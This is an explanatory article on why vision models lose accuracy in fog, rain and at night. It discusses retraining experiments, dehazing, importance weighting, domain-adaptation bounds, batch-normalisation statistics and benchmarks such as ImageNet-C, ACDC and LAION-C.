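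The retrained detector fell short in light fog for another reason. It had to handle clear air and all ten fog levels, and it scored only 0.515 on clear frames. Relative to that score, it recovered 87% of the loss in the lightest fog. A detector trained only on the thickest fog might also recover more than 13% of the loss there, but it could not detect drones that rounding has erased.

### Real photographs

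*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports a version of the test on photographs from Swiss roads. The models label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. They are scored from 0 to 100 by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how closely the area a model assigns to each class overlaps the correct area. The paper compares DeepLabv3+, a widely used model, trained on normal daytime images from another dataset, Cityscapes, with versions trained on about 400 images of a single condition.

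| Trained on | Tested in fog | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 45.7 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 68.7 | 40.7 |
| Night | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 65.2 | 46.0 |

Training on fog images raised the score in fog by 23 points, and training on night images raised the score at night by 34 points. So in real photographs too, much of what the first model missed was still in the image. These results don't show exactly how much of the drop in score the training recovered, because the clear-weather score for these models comes from different streets.

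In the rain row, a model trained only on rainy images scored 65.2 in fog, 85% of the way from the normal model's score to the fog-trained model's. Rain and fog both lower contrast, but the team also recorded both sets with the same camera, a different type from the one used for Cityscapes. The camera is therefore part of the "unfamiliar input", and the gain from retraining on fog includes learning to handle its images. FogDrive avoids this problem because its clear and foggy frames are identical except for the fog.

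Sakaridis and colleagues also collected evidence of lost information that doesn't depend on any model. Their annotators first labelled each image without help and left doubtful pixels blank. They then filled in or corrected what they could using a clear photograph of the same place and the surrounding video. The pixels that changed are those a careful person could not label from the single image. The study also used a score that rewards a model for marking exactly these pixels as uncertain. Perfect marking raised the fog-trained model's score by 4.4 points and the night-trained model's by 7.9, which suggests that the night images had lost more information.

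### Restoring the image instead

Engineers can also remove the fog from the image (dehazing) and leave the detector unchanged. In the invented example, this works as well as retraining. Dividing the contrast of 0.12 by 0.30 restores it to 0.4 but also raises the noise from 0.02 to 0.067. The old threshold of 0.2 is now three standard deviations from both objects and empty patches, so the error rate is 0.1%, the same as with the best threshold. At 50 m, the same correction gives the same 31% error rate.

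Dehazing can't add information about an image's label. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, rules this out for any processing of the image. Turgeman and Tirer prove that in two-class problems, the best possible classifier for the processed images errs at least as often as the best possible one for the originals. Processing can still make an existing classifier more accurate, because it may bring unfamiliar images closer to the classifier's training data.

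Panwar and colleagues tested three dehazers, each applied before the detector trained on clear images. The first, the dark channel prior from 2009, needs no training. It assumes that in clear air nearly every small patch of an image contains something dark in at least one colour, and it treats any brightness there as airlight. The other two were versions of DehazeFormer-S, a neural network from 2023. One was used as published, and the other was trained further on FogDrive's pairs of clear and foggy frames.

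| Share of the lost mAP recovered | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark channel prior | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| DehazeFormer-S as published | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| DehazeFormer-S trained on FogDrive | 37% | 43% | about 34% |
| Detector trained on fog | 101% | 110% | 89% |

All three helped, but none came close to retraining. The fog-trained detector recovered 89% of the lost performance from the same foggy frames, so the frames still contained information that the combination of dehazer and clear-trained detector failed to use. Panwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a dehazer's inability to recover what fog has erased, which is a real limit but can't be the main reason.

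One likely reason is that dehazed images are unfamiliar to the detector too. A dehazer has to estimate the transmittance and the airlight from the image, and its mistakes produce colours, halos and amplified noise that are absent from clear training images. A dehazer may also smooth away a faint vehicle along with the fog. Training the detector on dehazed images should fix the unfamiliarity, but it would not help where the vehicle has been removed.

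The evidence points mostly to the first. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) compares several dehazers by running an object detector on hazy drone photographs that each had processed. When the detector was trained on clear images, its accuracy varied noticeably between dehazers. When detectors were trained on dehazed images, accuracy varied much less, so most of the differences between dehazers came from how well their output suited the detector.

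Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) varied the training data instead in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on sets of drone images in which 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% had artificial fog, then tested each detector on foggy and dehazed images. Dehazing clearly helped the detectors trained only on clear images. Detectors whose training set included fog performed similarly on foggy and dehazed images, and sometimes better on the foggy ones.

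The team also ran the detectors on video, with software that follows a drone from frame to frame. They scored the tracks on a scale where 1 is perfect and misses, false alarms and mix-ups lower the score. In the heaviest fog of one video, the clear-trained YOLO11s scored 0 on the foggy frames and 0.64 on the dehazed ones. A version trained on half fog scored 0.58 on the foggy frames and 0.11 after dehazing. This is a single video and an extreme case. With full fog training, the detector scored almost the same on foggy and dehazed frames.

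### Why a better-looking image may not help

Researchers usually judge a dehazer by how closely its output matches the clear original. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixels, and 255 is the highest brightness value. A second score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows.

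The DehazeFormer-S trained on FogDrive scored much higher than the dark channel prior on both PSNR and SSIM. In dense fog, its PSNR was 22.8 decibels, a typical error of about 19 brightness levels per pixel. The dark channel prior reached 12.6 decibels, or about 60 levels, and its SSIM was lower than that of the unprocessed foggy image. Yet detection was better with the dark channel prior in light and dense fog, and equally good with either method in medium fog.

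PSNR counts every pixel equally, while a detector depends on the few that outline the vehicle. Suppose a distant car covers 20 by 15 pixels of a 1,280 by 960 frame and differs from the road by 40 brightness levels. If a dehazer erases the car completely, an image that scored 22.8 decibels loses only about 0.005 decibels. If another dehazer keeps every outline but makes the whole image 60 levels too dark, its image scores 12.6 decibels, even though the car is still there. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the dark channel prior does well because it exaggerates contrast, which makes the image less faithful but strengthens the outlines.

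In the drone experiment, Pouladi and colleagues compared four dehazers and chose DehazeFormer for all their detection tests because it had the best PSNR and SSIM. Given the mismatch described above, another dehazer might have helped their clear-trained detectors more.

### The same test on artificial distortions

Retraining can also show whether a benchmark is solvable. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even in training sets of billions of web images. A model could score low on these images because it generalises badly or because the distortions have removed the information needed to classify them. To find out which, the team further trained a large vision model on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions, then tested it on new images. The model had to choose among 16 categories, so guessing would be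 right about 6% of the time.

At the distortions' strongest setting, retraining raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0% for "vertical lines", but only from 14.7% to 47.7% for "mosaic". The model scored 99.8% on undistorted images, so retraining recovered 88% of the lost accuracy in the first case and 39% in the second.

This may be because the vertical-lines version keeps more of the object's shape than the strongest mosaic does and adds no misleading pictures. The mosaic cuts the image into 784 tiles and replaces each with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour. The vertical-lines version redraws the image as short strokes, which have the average colour of their region and roughly follow the local outlines. This difference was not apparent before retraining, when the two accuracies were less than five points apart.

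Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on cues that people would not use. The test measures all the information an image contains about its label, including information in the background. In a street scene, a detector could likewise learn where vehicles usually appear and score well with less evidence from the vehicle itself.

### Only an upper bound

The error left after retraining is at least as large as the irreducible error, and may be much larger, because the detector may also have too few training examples, too small a network or poorly chosen training settings. In FogDrive, the clear-trained detector fell 0.308 short of a perfect score in clear air, and the fog-trained one fell 0.353 short in the densest fog, so most of the second shortfall probably has little to do with fog.

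A better detector can lower this upper bound, but no detector's score can establish a lower bound, because a better detector might succeed where that one failed. A lower bound has to come from how the image forms. For example, if rounding gives a frame with a drone and a frame without one exactly the same pixel values, no detector that sees only one of these frames can tell whether the drone is there.

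## Why does accuracy in clear weather not carry over?

The retraining experiments showed that moderately foggy images often still contain the information a detector needs, but a detector trained on clear images fails to use it. This is partly because clear images provide little or no evidence about how to classify foggy ones, and partly because of what happens inside a network when fog changes the numbers passing through it.

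### Giving rare fog more weight

Suppose a training set contains some fog, but less than the classifier will meet in use. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying the loss on each training example by a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

This is importance weighting. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why it works. If $L(x)$ is a classifier's expected loss on input $x$, the average weighted loss over the training distribution is

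$$\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x)\,dx = \int p_{\text{use}}(x)\,L(x)\,dx$$

The training probability cancels, which leaves the average loss in use. This assumes covariate shift, because $L(x)$ has to be the same in training and in use.

For example, suppose 1% of the training images are foggy, but 20% of the images in use will be. Each foggy training image gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each clear one gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Training has to choose between two classifiers:

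| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in clear air | 2% | 3% |
| Error in fog | 40% | 10% |
| Unweighted error on the training set | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Weighted error on the training set | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Error in use | 9.6% | 4.4% |

Ordinary training picks A, and weighted training picks B, which makes less than half as many errors in use.

If the training set contains no fog, each clear image gets a weight of 0.80, and no foggy images carry the remaining weight. The weighted error is 1.6% for A and 2.4% for B, so weighted training picks A. This total doesn't include A's errors in fog, which add 8 percentage points in use.

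Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the expected weighted loss equals the loss in use if every kind of example that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in training. Otherwise, the expected weighted loss is too low for every classifier. They propose collecting a few labelled examples from the conditions of use and adding those unlike any training example directly to the training set. For fog, this requires collecting and labelling foggy images.

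Weighting also becomes unreliable when fog is very rare. If only 10 of 1,000 training images are foggy and each has a weight of 20, every mistake on a foggy image adds 2 percentage points to the weighted error, so the choice of classifier can depend on the peculiarities of those 10 images. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, warn of poor performance when the weights are large. Shimodaira suggested raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 would cut the weight of 20 to about 4.5, which makes the result steadier, but the weighted loss would no longer match the loss in use.

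For real images, engineers also have to estimate the weights, and Kimura and Hino report that the estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions differ greatly. Fang and colleagues describe a further problem with deep networks, which is that estimating good weights requires good image features, but learning those features requires the weights. One solution is to alternate between estimating the weights and learning the features throughout training.

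### Rare fog and flexible networks

In the example, training could improve accuracy in fog only by reducing accuracy in clear air. But a large neural network can often fit both kinds of training image, and once its loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 20 changes little. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that weights influenced a deep network's predictions early in training. In its tests of covariate shift, weighting made little difference to accuracy, although the team suspected that its datasets were unsuitable for testing this.

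Whether such a network's training set contains any fog may matter more than how much it contains. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small photographs with two artificial distortions, motion blur and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), and varied the proportions. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

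The 0.18% of foggy images in BDD100K could help more than their tiny effect on the average loss suggests. But impulse noise looks much the same in every image, whereas fog's appearance varies with density, distance and light, so a network probably needs more examples of fog.

### A bound on the error in fog

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error in new conditions that relies partly on unlabelled images. Their theorem covers two-class problems. Let $h$ be a classifier from some family, such as all networks with a given structure. Its error in fog is at most

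$$\varepsilon_{\text{fog}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{clear}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

**Error in clear air, $\varepsilon_{\text{clear}}(h)$.** An ordinary test set provides a good estimate of this.

The divergence term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$, is the largest difference between how often two classifiers from the family disagree in clear air and how often the same two disagree in fog. If two networks disagree on 1% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, the term is at least 59%.

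The **joint error**, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of clear-air error and fog error that a single classifier can achieve. It includes irreducible error, so if fog hides so much that even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time in fog, $\lambda$ is at least 30%.

For the proof, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. The error of $h$ in fog is at most the error of $h^*$ in fog plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most their disagreement rate in clear air plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in clear air is at most the sum of their clear-air errors.

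The bound can be informative for a very simple family. For the invented contrast detector at 20 m, the family is the set of all possible thresholds. The three terms are about 0%, 50% and 0.2%, and their sum is close to the detector's real error of 50%.

Neural networks are far more flexible. Suppose the family contains a network $h$ and another that gives the same answers in clear air and the opposite answers in fog. A large network could do this, because fog is usually easy to recognise. The rate of disagreement between the two networks rises from 0% in clear air to 100% in fog, so the divergence term is 100%, and the bound allows any error rate.

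The terms are also hard to estimate. Estimating the joint error requires labelled foggy images, and engineers with enough of them could measure the error in fog directly. Estimating $d$ from a limited number of images adds another term, which grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, bringing this term below 100% would take roughly 700 million unlabelled images from each condition.

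In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the full value of its bound. They then calculated four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, and all four were above 100%. Using part of the training data to set up the calculation made some of them much tighter. The tightest bound that needed no labels from the new conditions used importance weights, so it applies only if the training data covers those conditions.

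If the bound on a classifier's error in fog is above 100%, the theory gives no guarantee. The classifier may still be accurate, so its error has to be measured by tests in fog.

### Stored averages from clear air

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer calculates features, such as the strength of vertical edges at every position, and passes them to the next. Many image networks rescale each feature $z$ between layers, a step known as batch normalisation:

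$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the feature's mean and standard deviation over all positions in the current batch of images. In use, the network may receive only one image at a time, so it relies on averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training. If the training images were taken in clear weather, these averages describe the feature in clear weather.

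Suppose a feature measures local brightness, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 in clear air. In fog with a transmittance of 0.3 and an airlight of 200, the fog equation gives a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 15. Before scaling by the learned $\gamma$ and shifting by the learned $\beta$, normalizing with the stored averages gives clear images a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but foggy images a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In fog, the next layer therefore receives values that are nearly all high and vary little. Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from foggy images restores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

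Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of artificially distorted photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 distortions, including fog, to 50,000 photographs at five strengths. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which expresses a network's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network.

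The team recalculated the averages from distorted images, which requires no labels, and left the rest of the network unchanged. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and the error fell for all 15 distortions. All 25 networks in a standard software library improved, often by about 10 points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% when they recalculated the averages from only 32 distorted images.

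Schneider and colleagues suggest that shifts in the mean and variance of features explain most of the accuracy lost on distorted images, but their figures support a smaller share. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on undistorted images and 39.2% on distorted ones. Correcting for the shifts raised the score on distorted images to 50.7%, recovering 31% of the loss. This is strong evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed one thing inside the network and measured the result.

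The team also found that error tended to be higher the further a distortion moved the feature averages. But when they fitted this relationship to one weather distortion, spatter, it predicted an average error of 43% for the others, while the actual average was 54%.

Fog in a street scene is harder to correct than the brightness example. Batch normalisation uses one mean and one standard deviation for all positions in the image, but transmittance falls with distance. The correction can therefore adjust for the average haze, but it treats near and distant objects alike. It also needs images that share the same kind of distortion. When Schneider and colleagues mixed images with different types and strengths of distortion, recalculating the mean and standard deviation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A car that drives in and out of fog banks could have a similar problem.

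Networks without batch normalisation have the same weakness, so batch normalisation is not its root cause. Two versions of ResNet-50 without it had an mCE of about 72%, better than the uncorrected network but much worse than the corrected one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that fog and other distortions shift the features in those networks too, but that the clear-air averages are built into the learned parameters, where they are harder to correct.

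### Texture and other shortcuts

A classifier can also fail because it learned to rely on something that fog removes. Wang and colleagues define shortcut learning as relying on simple patterns in the data instead of the properties that define the task. In one of their examples, every image of one class contains the same piece of text. A network can learn to recognise the text, and it then misclassifies any other image that contains it.

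Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on every training image gives a low loss. It also works on test images from the same source. Networks can extract a lot from cues that people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs until only very fine detail remained, nearly invisible to a person. Networks trained and tested on these images still assigned more than half of them to the correct one of 1,000 categories.

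In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, and too little on shape. A year later they described this as one example of a broader problem, shortcut learning. Fog would severely test such a network because it hides texture before large outlines.

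One way to test the idea is to change the training images. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints each photograph in the style of another picture. This changes the texture but largely keeps the shapes, so texture becomes a poor guide to the label. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with such images had an mCE of 69.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary version.

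The intervention behind that result changes more than the network's reliance on texture. Style transfer also alters colours and contrast, so the network sees a wider range of images. Recalculating both networks' feature averages reduced the gap in mCE from 7.4 points to 2.7 (59.5% for the style-trained network and 62.2% for the ordinary one), so much of the benefit overlapped with a correction unrelated to shape.

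### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues analyzed distortions by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky that is lighter on one side. High frequencies are the pixel-to-pixel changes that form fine detail.

The fog and low contrast in these benchmarks mostly alter low frequencies. Random pixel noise affects all frequencies equally, but natural images contain little high-frequency content, so noise has its largest relative effect there. The team hypothesized that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, which helps against noise but makes it more vulnerable to fog.

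They compared normally trained networks with ones trained on images with added random noise, using ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark of small images in ten categories. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths of each distortion. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons.

| | CIFAR-10-C, normal training | CIFAR-10-C, noise training | ImageNet-C, normal training | ImageNet-C, noise training |
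|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 96% | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 44% | 36% |

On CIFAR-10-C, training with noise raised the error in fog from 10% to 28%, while greatly reducing the error on shot noise. Average accuracy over all distortions rose from 77% to 83%, so the average alone would not have shown the loss in fog.

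Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise of a fixed total strength only at chosen frequencies. The normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was at the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network did far better when it was at high frequencies.

They also trained networks with an input filter that removed part of the frequency range. On ImageNet-C, removing high frequencies cut accuracy in fog from 57% to 40%, while removing the lowest frequencies raised it to 65%. These experiments are also interventions, and they support the claim that relying on low frequencies reduces accuracy in this kind of fog.

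The filter results fit poorly with the texture account. Removing fine detail lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in fog, compared with 5 on undistorted images. If reliance on that detail were the main problem in fog, removing it should have helped there. The benchmark's artificial fog may explain the conflict. It ignores distance and lacks the photon noise of a real camera, so fine detail survives better than it would on a distant object in real fog. Both accounts could hold on a real road, with fine detail useful on nearby objects and lost on distant ones.

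The frequency account also failed one direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped in fog, but accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell at every fog strength, from 96% to 91% at the lightest and from 74% to 46% at the densest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content at low frequencies.

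Visual similarity may matter more than matching frequencies. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of ordinary image transformations, such as shifts and colour changes. They used the features of a trained network to measure the distance between each distortion and the closest imitation each combination could produce. For 12 of the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6, where 1 means identical ordering. This is a correlation across training recipes that also differ in other ways. Visual similarity would still explain some unexpected successes. An image overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on motion blur without ever having seen it.

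### Networks trained on much more data

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. These networks were trained on ImageNet or smaller image collections. The experiments explain how that generation of networks failed, but their numbers are not reliable estimates for current models.

Schneider and colleagues had already found that recalculating the batch-normalisation averages gave little or no benefit in some versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network. Recalculation lowered the mCE from 66.6% to 56.7% in a version trained only on ImageNet, but only from 51.7% to 51.6% in one first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. In a still larger version, it raised the mCE from 45.7% to 47.3%.

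One plausible reason is that billions of photographs include many dim, blurred and hazy ones, so the stored averages and learned features already allow for them. In importance-weighting terms, many distortions that were absent from the smaller collection are present but rare in the larger one. Model size seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found that models with more than 100 million parameters gained almost no extra robustness for the added computation.

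Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with the others, usually don't use batch normalisation. They rescale features with a mean and standard deviation calculated from each input, so they don't rely on stored clear-air averages. Fog can still produce features unlike those the later layers learned to handle, as it probably does in the convolutional networks without batch normalisation. The texture and frequency findings depend on what a network learned from its data, so they need separate tests in vision transformers.

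## How badly do classifiers do in tests, and have newer models changed that?

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was for several years the standard test of how well classifiers cope with poor images. Its 15 distortions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (including fog) and digital effects such as compression. Networks train on clean photographs, and the rules discourage training on the distortions, so in 2019 a good score suggested that a network could handle images unlike its training images.

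### Fog in ImageNet-C

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages one score per distortion, each relative to AlexNet because some distortions are harder than others. If $E_s$ is a network's error rate at fog strength $s$, its corruption error for fog is

$$\text{CE}_{\text{fog}} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

If AlexNet gets 80% of the foggy images wrong, averaged over the five fog strengths, a network with a corruption error of 66 gets about 53% of them wrong.

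| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error, fog | Mean over all 15 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 84 | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 75 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 78 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 66 | 76.7 |

Part of this progress is simply better accuracy on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative score, which compares how much each network's error rises above its own error on clean images:

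$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_s - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50 averaged 105 on this measure across the 15 distortions, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two models.

That conclusion is probably too harsh for fog. In the example above, fog raises AlexNet's error by 36.5 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 29, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 79. The score stays below 100 as long as AlexNet's error in fog is above 58%.

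The relative score also penalises accurate networks, because their error can rise by more. If a distortion made every answer wrong, AlexNet's error would rise by 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76, so ResNet-50 would score 135 even though the two networks did equally badly. Some larger networks in the same study improved even on this measure, and ResNeXt-101 scored 80.

### Fog that thickens with distance

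ImageNet-C generates its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding a random offset. This produces a different cloudy texture for each photograph, which can cover a nearby car while leaving the hills behind it visible.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, replaced this texture with the standard fog equation, in which less light gets through as distance increases. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so they used a neural network to estimate depth from each photograph. To check whether estimated depth was adequate, they applied three of their distortions to scenes with known depth, using both the estimated and true values. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

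They also matched the strength of their fog to ImageNet-C's, using structural similarity to the original photographs. Any difference between the two benchmarks should therefore come mostly from where the fog is, and less from how much there is.

Networks also did badly on the new distortions, and they ranked in broadly the same order as on ImageNet-C. But one combination of training methods that had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C helped much less on the 3D version. Some of the earlier progress was apparently specific to distortions that ignore distance. The main comparison pools fog with the other distortions, so it doesn't show how much of this applies to fog.

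Most ImageNet photographs also show one large object close to the camera, and realistic fog obscures nearby objects least. A road scene with a pedestrian 50 m away is a harder test, whichever type of fog the researchers add.

### Models trained on images from the web

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on billions of web images. They easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's in LAION, a large public collection of web images. The distance between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40 on a standard measure of how far apart image collections are, compared with about 70 between LAION and the team's own benchmark, LAION-C.

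A model may do well in fog because it generalises or because it has simply seen a lot of fog. A driver in fog has no reason to care which, but the difference matters for predicting how the model will perform in conditions that few people have photographed, such as headlights shining through fog onto a dirty lens.

LAION-C uses six distortions: the mosaic and vertical lines from the retraining test, "glitched" images with displaced strips and colours, a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares, overlaid geometric shapes, and "stickers" cut from other photographs. The team tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

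| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Glitched | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Checkerboard | 53% | 63% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | 29% | 36% | 53% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%. Each participant saw only two distortions, so the best human score, 55.2%, combines the results of the best person on each. A version of ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%, although it was right on 81.2% of undistorted ImageNet photographs. Newer models have become much better at handling unfamiliar images.

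Their lead over people comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. At the strongest setting, the stickers covered about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models recognised some images from the remaining background. On a road, a detector that relies on background could make a mistake about a pedestrian in an unusual place.

People and models also often failed on different images. The team measured this with a score that is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. The score between people and models was roughly 0.15 to 0.45. A model that beats people on average could still miss a pedestrian whom most drivers would see.

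None of LAION-C's six distortions is fog, and naming the main object in a photograph is easier than finding a small one far down a road. LAION-C is good evidence that unfamiliar input causes fewer errors than it used to, but it has little bearing on how well models recognize objects whose contrast has fallen below the camera's noise.

### Real fog, rain, snow and night

ACDC, the Swiss dataset from the retraining test, contains real photographs of roads in fog, rain and snow and at night. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) compare models trained on ACDC's labelled images, including their own compact network. The scores are mIoU on the test images, on a scale from 0 to 100.

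| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet-W48 | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| LiDSeg | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

Every model did worst at night and second worst in fog. LiDSeg is no more accurate than the older HRNet-W48 in fog or at night, but it has 40 million parameters instead of 66 million and can run on a small computer in a vehicle.

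The bigger change is in models that have never trained on ACDC. In the 2021 retraining test, DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7 in fog and 25.0 at night without such training. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) reports a score of 77.6 over all the bad conditions for REIN, which adds a few trainable parts to a large pretrained network. REIN did not train on ACDC images, yet it beat HRNet-W48, which did and scored 75.0. REIN's pretraining may well have included photographs of fog and darkness, so this doesn't prove that it generalises to conditions it has never seen. It is still a large improvement in how well a model trained on a clear-weather driving dataset handles bad weather.

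### How fog can score higher than clear weather

Shapiro and colleagues trained REIN further on ACDC's clear images and tested it on the validation images, which are separate from the test images above. They trained a second version on images from all the conditions.

| Further training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Clear | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 57.8 |
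| All conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

The first version scored 5 points higher in fog than in clear weather, although its driving images were all clear. This is probably because the foggy photographs show easier scenes. Shapiro and colleagues found the same pattern in object detection, where a detector trained on all conditions scored 53 in fog and 32 in clear weather. They found that objects in the clear images were smaller on average and that more of them belonged to categories that are hard to detect.

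They offer this explanation for detection, but object size affects pixel labels too. Suppose a model draws the outline of a car one pixel too far in on every side. The overlap is 96% if the car fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, but 64% if it fills 10 by 10.

Fog can also keep the hardest objects out of a test, because annotators may not be able to see them. ACDC's annotators consulted clear-weather photographs, which could reveal a hidden building but not which cars were there on the foggy day. If the surrounding video didn't reveal a distant car either, missing it wouldn't lower a model's score.

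In Leta and colleagues' results, LiDSeg scored 76.7 in fog and 70.1 in rain on the validation images, but 74.0 in fog and 78.6 in rain on the test images. Choosing different photographs from the same dataset reversed the order of the two conditions, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one kind of weather is harder than another.

Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem by adding artificial fog to clear photographs of streets. Its densest fog has an attenuation coefficient of 0.02 per metre, or a visibility of about 150 m. Leta and colleagues list scores for nine standard networks with no component designed for fog, and all nine scored 13 to 22 points lower in it. DeepLabv3+, for example, fell from 79.6 to 61.6. So even fairly light fog can lower scores considerably when the scene stays the same, though the artificial fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect the scores.

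### Why night is hardest

The version of REIN trained on night images also did worst at night, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. Photon noise and saturated lights also hide part of the scene.

Leta and colleagues add that darkness changes an image less uniformly than fog does. When they compared clear and degraded images, the correlation between changes in different image channels was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 for night. Their network adjusts whole channels at once, which suits fog better than a street with scattered lamps at night.

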